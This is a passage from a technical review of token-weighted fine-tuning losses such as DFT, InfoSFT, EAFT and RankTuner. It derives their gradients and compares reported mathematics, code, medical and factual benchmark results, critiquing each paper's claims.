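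Liu and colleagues conclude that a low probability is a strong sign of an inessential token, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. A tiny p-value shows that two distributions differ. It gives little indication of how many core tokens a given cut-off would discard. The labels also mark a token's importance, not its accuracy, so "Sydney" is a core token in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" even though it is wrong. If most core tokens already have high probabilities, the model also has little left to learn from them.

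Their argument about wording is more persuasive. If the demonstration has "roughly" where the model would write "about", ordinary SFT strongly trains the model to switch words, which improves nothing. Training on several answers per question addresses this directly, but it multiplies the cost of the data, and the benefit was uneven in their trial with three answers.

### Deriving dynamic fine-tuning

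DFT, which weights each token by the model's own probability for it, comes from an attempt to make SFT more like reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* starts from importance sampling, which computes an average under one distribution using draws from another, weighting each draw by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions.

Take one position, with *y* for the demonstrated token and *p* for the model's probability of it. The demonstration effectively gives *y* a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1/*p*, and the SFT gradient becomes an average over tokens *k* drawn from the model:

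$$-\nabla \log \pi_y = -\sum_k \pi_k\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[k=y]}{\pi_k}\, \nabla \log \pi_k = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_k}\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]\,\nabla \log \pi_k\right].$$

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding gradient is the average of a reward times ∇log π_k. Here the reward is 1 for matching the demonstration and 0 otherwise, with an extra factor of 1/π_k in front. DFT removes the extra factor by multiplying the loss by *p*. With sg for stop-gradient and *p_t* for the probability of the demonstrated token at position *t*, the loss is

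$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t.$$

Because the stop-gradient holds the weight constant, the gradient at one position is

$$-p\,\nabla \log p = -p \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{p} = -\nabla p,$$

which is exactly the gradient of −*p*. DFT therefore maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, where SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms. That sum has a plain meaning. If the model drew one token at each position, always with the demonstration's text as the prefix, it is the number of tokens the model would match on average.

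The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, the loss would be −*p* log *p*, which rises from 0 at *p* = 0 to a peak at *p* = 1/e (about 0.37), then falls back to 0 at *p* = 1. Gradient descent would therefore push the probability of any demonstrated token that started below 0.37 towards zero.

DFT's upward push on the target token's logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 0.25. With the probabilities used at the start, the pushes in the sentence about Sydney are 0.09 for "capital", 0.16 for "Australia", and 0.0475 each for "Sydney" and the full stop. "Sydney" gets 14% of the total push, compared with 73% under SFT.

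The derivation supports DFT less than it appears to. As explained earlier, the factor 1/*p* cancels on average, so it never made SFT's gradient on the logits unbounded. The reward is 1 for whatever token the demonstration contains, true or false, so "Canberra" still gets 0 when the demonstration has "Sydney". *On the Generalization of SFT* itself describes the reinforcement-learning view as only a theoretical lens.

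The loss also doesn't match its derivation. The derivation applies to whole answers and weights each one by the model's probability for the complete text, which would be about 10⁻²⁹ for 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8. The paper uses token-level weights instead to avoid numerical instability, citing PPO as precedent. This makes sense in practice, but it changes the goal from reproducing whole answers to matching single tokens after a given prefix.

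### GOLD, TaiLr and the opposite rule

Weighting demonstrated tokens by the model's own probability was already five years old. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, proposed an algorithm called GOLD, which treats fine-tuning as reinforcement learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. They too used importance sampling, with the model's probability in the numerator and the unknown probability of the demonstration in the denominator. They assumed that all *N* demonstrations were equally likely, which makes the denominator a constant that training can ignore. The gradient that GOLD follows upwards is

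$$\sum_t \pi(y_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t)\,\hat{Q}_t,$$

where Q̂_t estimates the reward still to come. In the simplest version Q̂_t is 1 everywhere, and the direction of the update is the same as DFT's. *On the Generalization of SFT* calls the assumption about *N* restrictive, and offers its own derivation as the more formal one. With one demonstration per prompt, both routes lead to the same token weight.

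GOLD differed in its safeguards. Pang and He first trained the model with the ordinary loss, updated the weights only periodically, and set a lower limit on the weights, which they tuned to values up to 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, "Sydney" at a probability of 0.05 would get a weight of 0.1. They also tried estimating Q̂_t from the probabilities a separately trained model assigned to the next few demonstrated tokens. On a question-writing task, the constant reward raised the score for overlap with human-written questions by 0.7 points over ordinary training, and the best estimated reward raised it by 1.9. The part of GOLD that DFT shares therefore contributed less of the improvement, at least on that task.

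A second precursor begins with noisy data. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, were concerned with flawed references, such as summaries containing claims that the source text does not support. Cross-entropy corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that grows without limit when the model finds the demonstrated token very unlikely. They replaced it with total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Between a target that puts everything on *y* and the model's distribution, that distance is

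$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-p) + \sum_{k \neq y}\pi_k\Big] = 1 - p.$$

Minimising the total variation distance from a single demonstrated token means maximising the token's probability *p*, as DFT does. TaiLr, the method of Ji and colleagues, weights each token by *p*/(γ + (1 − γ)*p*), with a stop-gradient on the weight. This equals DFT's weight at γ = 1 and SFT's at γ = 0. At γ = 0.1, "Sydney", with a probability of 0.05, gets a weight of 0.34. They wanted a weight between DFT's and SFT's because a single demonstrated token is a noisy sample of what people might write. They also set a minimum weight, since a barely trained model's probabilities are close to random.

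Focal loss leans the other way. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, were training systems that check up to about 100,000 candidate locations in an image, nearly all of them background. Each easy location adds only a small loss, but together they swamp the few locations that contain an object. The remedy was

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where γ is a separate setting from TaiLr's. At γ = 2, the value that worked best, an example with *p* = 0.9 has its loss divided by 100, while one with *p* at or below 0.5 has its loss divided by at most 4. "Sydney" would keep a weight of 0.90.

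The 2017 paper notes that this is the reverse of a robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers. DFT is closer to a robust loss. *On the Generalization of SFT* attributes the reversal to the fact that models used to underfit their data, whereas large language models tend to memorise it. That is a reasonable account of the average case, but the value of hard examples also depends on whether their labels are right. In object detection the labels were mostly right, so hard examples were mostly worth learning. Whether the same is true in fine-tuning depends more on the dataset than on how models have changed.

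### A dial between SFT and DFT

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place SFT and DFT in a single family of losses:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

When α is close to 0, *p*^α is approximately 1 + α log *p*, so the loss approaches −log *p*, the ordinary one. At α = 1 it is 1 − *p*, with DFT's gradient. The derivative of *f*_α with respect to *p* is −*p*^(α−1), and the derivative of *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), so the upward push on the demonstrated logit is

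$$p^{\alpha-1}\cdot p(1-p) = p^{\alpha}(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative of this push to zero gives α(1 − *p*) = *p*, so the push peaks at

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

For SFT the peak is at a token probability of 0, so the least likely tokens get the largest push. For DFT it is at 0.5. At α = 10, which *Beyond Log Likelihood* also tests, the peak moves to 0.91 and "Sydney" gets almost no push. The maximum push also shrinks, from 0.25 at α = 1 to 0.035 at α = 10, which again complicates comparisons at the same nominal learning rate.

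*Beyond Log Likelihood* calls losses that concentrate on likely tokens prior-leaning, because they rely on what the model learned in pretraining, and calls the others prior-averse. It recommends neither kind in general. Its rough measure of how far a model can be relied on is the average probability the model gives to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. For mathematics, the average was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 with Llama 3.1-8B. It was about 0.50 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles in which keyboard characters form large letters. At a probability of 0.01, a token's gradient under DFT is a hundredth of its gradient under SFT, so a model unfamiliar with the task would barely begin to learn it.

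The model's confidence in a token takes little compute to calculate, but it measures agreement with the data, not accuracy. A model that shared the data's mistakes would also be confident in them.

### Letting the batch set the dial

Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) chooses the exponent automatically. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, developed it after finding that a smaller learning rate already prevents much of the damage that fine-tuning does to general abilities. The weights follow a softmax over the negative token losses. Write ℓ for a token's loss, −log *p*, and τ for a temperature that controls how sharply the weights differ. Before normalisation, the weight is

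$$w = e^{-\ell/\tau} = p^{1/\tau}.$$

The second form, which Wang and colleagues point out, makes TALR a member of the α family with α = 1/τ.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an implementation that skips the normalisation. At each step, it averages the token losses within every answer, sets τ to the median of those averages across the batch, and raises any weight below 0.01 to 0.01. If the median is 2, as it might be for unfamiliar material, α is 0.5 and "Sydney" gets a weight of 0.22. If the median is 0.5, α is 2 and the formula gives 0.0025, which the floor raises to 0.01.

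TALR thus relies more on the model's expectations when the model predicts the batch well, which is consistent with the advice in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. This reliance also grows during training. As the model fits the data, the median loss falls, and a token that remains unlikely gets less and less weight. This helps if the token is an error, but hurts if it is a fact that the model has been slow to learn.

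### Masking the unlikely tokens

ProFit replaces the gradual weight with a cut-off:

$$w_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{sg}(p_t) > \tau],$$

where τ is now a fixed probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* tests the same kind of rule with a threshold of 0.2, at which "Sydney" is masked and the other three tokens in the example keep their full weight.

Above the cut-off, ProFit behaves exactly like SFT, so it pushes hardest on tokens just above it. A token with a probability of 0.21 gets a push of 0.79, while one at 0.19 gets none. DFT would give the two tokens nearly equal pushes of 0.17 and 0.15. ProFit uses the current model's probabilities, so a masked token such as "Canberra", at 0.05, would return only if training on other text raised its probability above the cut-off.

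Liu and colleagues support the mask with a theorem that the gradient on the parameters is at least a constant times 1 − *p*. The theorem sets only a minimum, so it doesn't guarantee, as they claim, that less likely tokens have larger gradients. A likely token's gradient can be far above its minimum. The theorem also assumes that the parameters can move every logit independently. It makes the concern about unlikely tokens plausible but doesn't prove that they always dominate.

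### Aiming for the middle

*InfoSFT* tries to answer the objection that DFT neglects new behaviour. *InfoSFT* first supposes that one knows *p\**, the probability that an expert would give to the demonstrated token. It then looks for the update that brings the model closest to the expert's whole distribution, under a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point in KL divergence. In the reinforcement-learning view, up to a constant factor, the best reward for the token is

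$$\text{logit}(p^*) - \text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here logit(*p*) is the log-odds of a probability and not the model's raw score. The token weight is *p* times this reward.

If *p\** were known, the rule's weights would reflect quality. Suppose the model gives both cities a probability of 0.05, while an expert would give "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.001. The weights would be 0.38 for "Canberra" and −0.20 for "Sydney", so training would encourage the true word and penalise the false one. The rule would also stop changing the probability of a phrase once the model used it as often as the expert does.

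Nobody knows *p\** for each token, however, so *InfoSFT* replaces it with a constant of 0.93 and cuts off negative values:

$$w = p\,\big[\text{logit}(0.93) - \text{logit}(p)\big]_+.$$

Both cities now get a weight of 0.28. The constant comes from the model's own average token probability on its correct answers, which ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 across models and datasets. In tests, 0.93 was consistently close to the best value. The cut-off prevents the formula from penalising words such as "is" and "of", which the model predicts with near certainty and needs for fluent text. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a constant still improves on both SFT and DFT. But the approximation removes the expert's view of the individual token, which was the only external quality signal in the derivation.

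The three rules compare as follows, where the push is the weight times 1 − *p*.

| Probability *p* | SFT weight | SFT push | DFT weight | DFT push | InfoSFT weight | InfoSFT push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |

The ratios within a column matter more than the absolute sizes, since InfoSFT's weights are fixed only up to a constant factor. DFT weights a token with probability 0.5 fifty times as heavily as one with probability 0.01, while InfoSFT weights it eighteen times as heavily. InfoSFT's weight peaks at a probability of about 0.57 and its push at about 0.35. Compared with DFT, InfoSFT downweights unlikely tokens less sharply, and it also effectively excludes tokens that the model has already learned to predict well.

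### Two kinds of unlikely token

Within a given batch, all the rules so far depend on *p* alone. But a probability of 0.05 can come from very different distributions. One model may give "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05, while another may spread its probability evenly over "Sydney" and 19 other cities. Three recent methods use the rest of the distribution to distinguish these cases.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use entropy, which is low when the model is sure of its choice and high when it is undecided. They call a token with low probability and low entropy a confident conflict. Such tokens are common in SFT data, which other people or models wrote, and rare in text that the model generates itself. When Diao and colleagues masked the tokens that fell in the lowest 15% on both measures, most of the usual loss of general abilities disappeared. Masking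 throws data away and depends on the exact thresholds, so their method, EAFT, uses a graded weight:

$$w_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}, \qquad H = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k,$$

where the program computes the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens. For "Sydney", the sure model gives a weight of 0.07 and the undecided one a weight of 1.

Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts do damage because their gradients are very large. But the gradients on the logits differ only modestly in size. The push on "Sydney" is 0.95 in both cases, and the full gradient vector is only about 38% longer for the sure model. The two models differ more in where the downward push lands. It falls entirely on "Canberra" in the sure model and is spread thinly over 19 cities in the undecided one. Overwriting one firm association may well do more harm, but that is a claim about the model's parameters,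 and the size of the gradient on the logits isn't enough to test it.

A confident conflict does not always involve an error. Diao and colleagues illustrate such conflicts with a picture of a ball labeled "truncated icosahedron" in the training data. The label is accurate and more specific than the word the model predicted, but EAFT would give it very little weight.

TrimSFT, the method in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, looks at the gap between the raw score of the demonstrated token and that of its strongest rival. It centres a bell-shaped weight on a moderate lead:

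$$\Delta_t = z_{y_t} - \max_{v \neq y_t} z_v, \qquad w_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Delta_t - m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

with *m* = 1.5 and a width τ of 0.8. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the weight is greatest when the demonstrated token is about 4.5 times as likely as its nearest rival. In the undecided model "Sydney" ties with its rivals and gets 0.17. In the sure model it trails so badly that its weight is practically zero.

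The paper uses the gap instead of the probability partly because probabilities bunch up near 1 while gaps keep growing. With these settings, that mostly makes no difference. When only one other token is a serious candidate, a token at 0.99 has a gap of 4.6 and a token at 0.999 has a gap of 6.9, but both get a weight below 0.001. The shape of the weight curve matters more. Two variants each lower the weights on only one side of the curve, and the one that keeps full weight on hard tokens did worse than SFT.

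A weight that rises with entropy can emphasise meaningless filler. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, give the example "The answer is, umm essentially 5". Entropy is high at "umm" because almost anything could appear there. A rule that emphasises low probabilities overcorrects at "essentially", which may be unlikely only because "basically" and "roughly" would do as well. Yu, Wei and colleagues want the weight to concentrate on the number, where the model ought to be sure and a mistake matters.

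Their method, RankTuner, combines the two statistics by way of ranks. Let *R* be the demonstrated token's position when the program sorts the vocabulary from most to least probable. The expected rank is the average position of a token drawn from the model, which is close to 1 for a sure model and large for an undecided one. The weight is

$$w = 2^{\,f(\mathbb{E}[R]) - f(R)}, \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{\log_2(x+1)}.$$

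The weight exceeds 1 when the demonstrated token ranks lower in the list than expected given the model's general uncertainty. Since *f* lies between 0 and 1, it stays between 0.5 and 2, a much narrower range than DFT's.

To test the idea, Yu and colleagues inserted noise tokens into text and measured what share of them landed in the top 10% of tokens by each indicator's importance score. The share was 55% for the entropy indicator, 40% for the probability indicator and 26% for RankTuner. Random selection would give 10%, so RankTuner still overrates noise, though less than the others do. A rule such as DFT, which gives unlikely tokens less weight, would presumably rank most inserted noise near the bottom, along with unfamiliar facts.

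The table gives the weight of "Sydney" for the two models when both assign it a probability of 0.05. For RankTuner, "Sydney" is assumed to fall in the middle of the tied cities.

| Rule | Sure model ("Canberra" at 0.95) | Undecided model (20 cities at 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ProFit, cut-off at 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| InfoSFT | 0.28 | 0.28 |
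| EAFT | 0.07 | 1 |
| TrimSFT | below 0.001 | 0.17 |
| RankTuner | 1.26 | about 1 |

EAFT and RankTuner both use the model's confidence, but in opposite ways. When a demonstration contradicts a confident prediction, EAFT treats the demonstration as a threat to the model's existing knowledge, whereas RankTuner treats the prediction as a mistake that urgently needs correcting.

Neither DFT nor any rule in the table can be right in every case. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" swap places in both the data and the model's predictions, the demonstrated token's probability, entropy, gap and rank stay the same. Each rule therefore gives "Canberra" the weight it gave "Sydney", even though only one answer is correct. A confidence weight can therefore stand in for quality only where the model is right more often than the data when the two disagree.

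## When do confidence weights beat ordinary cross-entropy, and when do they lose?

DFT weights each token by the model's own probability for it, and its best-known results are in mathematics. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports an experiment that trained five models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of problems with step-by-step solutions. Each model answered every problem in five test sets 16 times at temperature 1.0, which samples tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

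| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT's lead over SFT ranges from 1.4 to 13.6 points. The relative gap varies less, with DFT scoring 1.4 to 1.8 times as high as SFT. SFT sometimes lowered scores on hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 6.7% of the AIME 2024 competition problems before fine-tuning, 2.5% after SFT and 8.6% after DFT.

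With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, DFT overtook SFT's best final accuracy within 10 to 20 training steps. At 256 examples per step, that is at most 5,120 solutions, about 5% of the data. A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from so few examples, so DFT probably brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

The weights had to act on individual tokens. Weighting each answer by the probability of its whole text left accuracy at 15.75%, and weighting it by the geometric mean of its token probabilities brought accuracy to only 17.21%.

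The gap between SFT and DFT narrowed when the same Qwen model was trained for three epochs on better data. The data consisted of about 45,000 problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, after a program had removed solutions it could not verify. SFT then reached 29.16% and DFT 38.19%. The new data and longer training gave SFT 11 points, nearly as much as changing the loss had added on the original data.

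DFT did worse than SFT on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. *On the Generalization of SFT* attributes this to DFT reinforcing the model's existing predictions.

### Code and reinforcement learning

For programming, the models were trained on the best-rated answers to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of scored answers. On MultiPL-E, which covers eight programming languages, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 57.8% before fine-tuning, 57.6% after SFT and 62.3% after DFT. Two smaller models gained 2.6 and 2.7 points more from DFT than from SFT. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, SFT lowered the 7B model's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. SFT's 7.3-point drop accounts for more than half of DFT's 12.8-point lead on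 HumanEval.

That lead depends heavily on the data. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues trained the same model on 75,000 coding examples. SFT now raised HumanEval from 61.6% to 80.4%, and the DFT-type loss reached 83.5%, a lead of 3.1 points.

*On the Generalization of SFT* also compares DFT with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated four answers to each of 100,000 problems, and a program kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. SFT and DFT used these as training data, while DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect answers. PPO and GRPO used new answers that the model generated during training. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

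| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own answers | 23.20 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 23.97 |
| PPO | 28.66 |
| DFT on NuminaMath solutions | 31.58 |
| GRPO | 32.00 |
| DFT on the model's own correct answers | 35.43 |

Plain DFT scored slightly below GRPO. The version that beat GRPO also checked the final answer, which adds an external quality signal for the whole response. Another comparison in the paper lists plain DFT at 30.67% for what appears to be the same setting, so a difference of less than a point here means little.

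The most informative comparison is between SFT and DFT on the model's own correct answers, because only the loss differs. DFT led by 11.5 points, and the gain can't come from learning less of another writer's style, since the model wrote all the training text itself. SFT on such data largely reproduces the distribution the answers came from, including its occasional mistakes. DFT concentrates probability on the tokens the model already favors, which helps when test answers are sampled randomly.

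### Familiar and unfamiliar material

The broadest comparison, by Li and colleagues, covers 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. Their main alternative to the standard SFT loss is −*p*, which has the same gradient as DFT. They place tasks on a "model-capability continuum" according to how much useful knowledge the model has from pretraining, which they measure by the average probability it assigns to the demonstrated tokens.

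| Task and model | Average probability | Before fine-tuning | SFT | −*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1-8B | about 0.8 | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B | about 0.8 | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | about 0.8 | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.8 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.2-3B | 0.50 | 19.48 | 37.99 | 36.29 |
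| Medicine, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 18.59 | 35.13 | 35.02 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Figfont puzzles, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The mathematics rows closely match the DFT results, as expected, because the set-up largely follows that experiment. In medicine, the differences rise with the average probability, from −1.7 points for the model least familiar with the material to +0.3 for the most familiar. Li and colleagues treat these differences as statistical noise. Four models are weak evidence of a trend, but the order is the one expected from the continuum. The differences on individual medical tests were also much larger than the averages. With Llama 3.1-8B, −*p* led by 12.8 points on the medical questions of GPQA and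 trailed by 10.1 on one version of MedBullets.

The figfont puzzles, which use large letters made of keyboard characters, have a second score that gives credit for partly correct text. SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 44.9 to 82.5, while −*p* lowered it to 10.2. The model trained with −*p* failed to fit even its training data, where its average token probability was lower than the SFT model's, although minimising −*p* means maximising this average.

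Puzzles that no pretraining text contains are an extreme case. A more practical one is instruction data in seven languages with little online text, among them Marathi, Yoruba and Zulu. Training on this data with −*p* improved both Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but less than SFT did. Llama's average score rose from 7.1% to 11.5% with −*p* and to 16.1% with SFT. Qwen's rose from 7.7% to 13.3% with −*p* and to 16.2% with SFT.

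The measure reflects familiarity with the text more than ability. Llama 3.1-8B assigned the mathematical solutions about the same average probability as the Qwen models did, yet it solved under 1% of the test problems before fine-tuning. Answer format may explain some of that failure. Li and colleagues themselves warn that predicted probability can differ from capability, especially when a model is confidently wrong. Within mathematics, the average probabilities all lie between 0.76 and 0.81, too close together to explain why the gain over SFT varied from 4 to 16 points.

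### Dropping a few tokens

A simpler loss gave almost the same gain in mathematics as −*p*. Li and colleagues kept SFT's equal weights but ignored any token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.04% with this cut-off, compared with 32.75% with −*p* and 17.00% with SFT. The 7B model scored 38.16% with the cut-off and 36.51% with −*p*, and for Llama and DeepSeekMath the cut-off came within half a point of −*p*. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from reducing the influence of unlikely tokens. Weighting the remaining tokens by confidence adds little, so these results don't specifically support DFT's derivation from reinforcement learning.

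A finer test ranked the tokens by their probability before training. The lowest tenth accounted for much of SFT's poor result, and training on the highest tenth alone worked best. Since this model gave more than 80% of the tokens probabilities above 0.55, the highest tenth almost certainly had probabilities very close to 1. A model has almost nothing left to learn from such tokens, which again suggests that the successful training brought out existing skills and taught little mathematics.

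Varying the exponent α, which interpolates between the two losses, had opposite effects at the two ends of the continuum. In mathematics, accuracy rose as α increased from 0.1 towards 1, the value that gives −*p*, and then stayed roughly level up to 10. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at 0.1 and fell rapidly as α approached 1.

### Larger models

If familiarity decides which loss is better, −*p* should improve relative to SFT as models grow. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 140,000 general instructions and compared the answers on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of which answer is better. After a correction for length, the model trained with −*p* won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion.

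The trend is clear, but the learning rate and batch size changed along with model size. The learning rate fell fiftyfold, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and then 10⁻⁶, and the batch size fell from 8 to 4 to 2. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of size.

A second sweep, in mathematics, covered models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the lead widened with each increase in size. This sweep is better evidence than the first because its learning rates differed only fivefold, but both sweeps cover a single model family.

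### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem for the reversal. It measures progress at the first instant of training by the probability of the right token. It assumes that each position has one right token and one demonstrated token, which may differ, and that training moves the logits directly, without interference between contexts. At the weak end, the model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. At the strong end, the right and demonstrated tokens have a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases.

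Write *y\** for the right token, *y* for the demonstrated one and *w* for the token weight, which is 1 for SFT and π_y for −*p*. Under these assumptions, the probability of the right token changes at the rate

$$w\,\pi_{y^*}\,\langle e_{y^*}-\pi,\; e_y-\pi\rangle.$$

If the demonstrated token is right, the inner product is a squared length, so it is positive. If the demonstrated token is wrong, the inner product is ‖π‖² − π_{y\*} − π_y, which is usually negative when the model is fairly sure of either the right token or the demonstrated one. For example, suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" and "Melbourne" 0.2 each.

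| Demonstrated token | Change in "Canberra", SFT | Change in "Canberra", −*p* |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.144 | +0.086 |
| Sydney | −0.216 | −0.043 |

If the data are always right, SFT makes faster progress than −*p*. The two losses tie when a quarter of the demonstrations give the wrong answer, "Sydney", and above that −*p* is faster. At 40%, SFT makes no progress on average. Without wrong labels, SFT is faster at both ends under the formula, so the full theorem requires the rate of wrong labels at the strong end to exceed some threshold. The theorem's informal statement omits this condition.

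The full theorem also limits how much the two token weights may differ on unlikely tokens relative to likely ones. The permitted ratio is below 10, and SFT and −*p* exceed it. Their weights differ by 1 − *p*, which approaches 1 for the least likely tokens and falls to 0.05 at the upper end of the theorem's range, a ratio of about 20. The example shows that the mechanism can work, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover the two losses it was applied to.

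The result for the weak end probably doesn't explain the failure on the puzzles. When every token has the same probability, the gradient of −*p* is SFT's gradient divided by the vocabulary size, and Adam-family optimisers largely cancel such a constant factor. The failure more likely comes from differences between tokens, because the few tokens the model can already predict get nearly all the weight.

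Li and colleagues tested the effect of label errors directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, with the original labels and again with some labels deliberately made wrong. The model answered 82% of questions correctly before fine-tuning. With the original labels, SFT raised accuracy to 95.0% and −*p* to 93.4%. With the altered labels, accuracy was 27.0% after SFT, about the level of guessing, and 91.6% after training with −*p*. A 7B model showed the same pattern.

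The paper describes the clean data as the weak end of the continuum and the noisy data as the strong end, although the model and the questions are the same. The outcome in this experiment depends on the accuracy of the data, which fits the formula better than a scale of model capability. The size of SFT's collapse is also puzzling, because the paper describes the noise as small, and a model that matched the label frequencies would still rank the right option first as long as most labels were right.

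### Rules that favour the middle

InfoSFT and TrimSFT give most weight to tokens of medium confidence. The comparison in *InfoSFT* uses 100,000 NuminaMath examples and three random seeds. The figures below are for MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Decoding is greedy, meaning the model always outputs its most probable next token.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
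|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 |

InfoSFT beat SFT on all three models, by 3.8 to 16.3 points. On a second set of competition problems (AMC), it beat SFT by 3.5 to 9.7 points, while DFT scored below SFT each time. The code results were closer. DFT beat SFT on HumanEval by 0.9 to 3.7 points. InfoSFT did about as well as DFT on the Qwen models and 3 points better on Llama.

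*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* reports results for TrimSFT on six base models, each trained for one epoch on 20,000 NuminaMath problems. The scores are mean accuracies over eight samples per problem on five test sets. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TrimSFT averaged 31.77%, against 29.30% for DFT and 15.47% for SFT. Its lead over DFT was less than one point on both Llama models, and DFT was slightly ahead on DeepSeekMath. Focal loss, which emphasises unlikely tokens, reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 14.63% before fine-tuning to 3.27%.

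Spectrum-adaptive fine-tuning (SAFT) adaptively interpolates between SFT's loss and a probability-weighted loss, to keep a useful training signal from unlikely tokens without letting them dominate. *Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment*, the paper that presents SAFT, claims state-of-the-art results in mathematics, better performance on tasks unlike the training data, and good results in general conversation. In its summary for lay readers, it also claims that SAFT filters out erroneous data while keeping a strong signal from difficult but correct steps. That claim is too strong for a rule based on confidence, though an adaptive balance can strike a better compromise on average.

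### Rival explanations

DFT's lead in mathematics could come partly from how researchers trained and tested the models. The three papers with the most relevant experiments control for different things.

| Possible cause of the lead | *On the Generalization of SFT* | Li and colleagues | *InfoSFT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the tests | Not in mathematics, where the temperature was 1.0 | Not in mathematics; temperature 0 in medicine and puzzles | Yes, with greedy decoding |
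| Untuned learning rate for SFT | Four rates, on one model | A search with one model per setting | Only on science questions and tool use |
| Reliance on Qwen mathematics models | Also Llama and DeepSeekMath | Also Llama and DeepSeekMath | Also Llama |
| Short training | One run of three epochs | No, one epoch | Two epochs on reasoning data |

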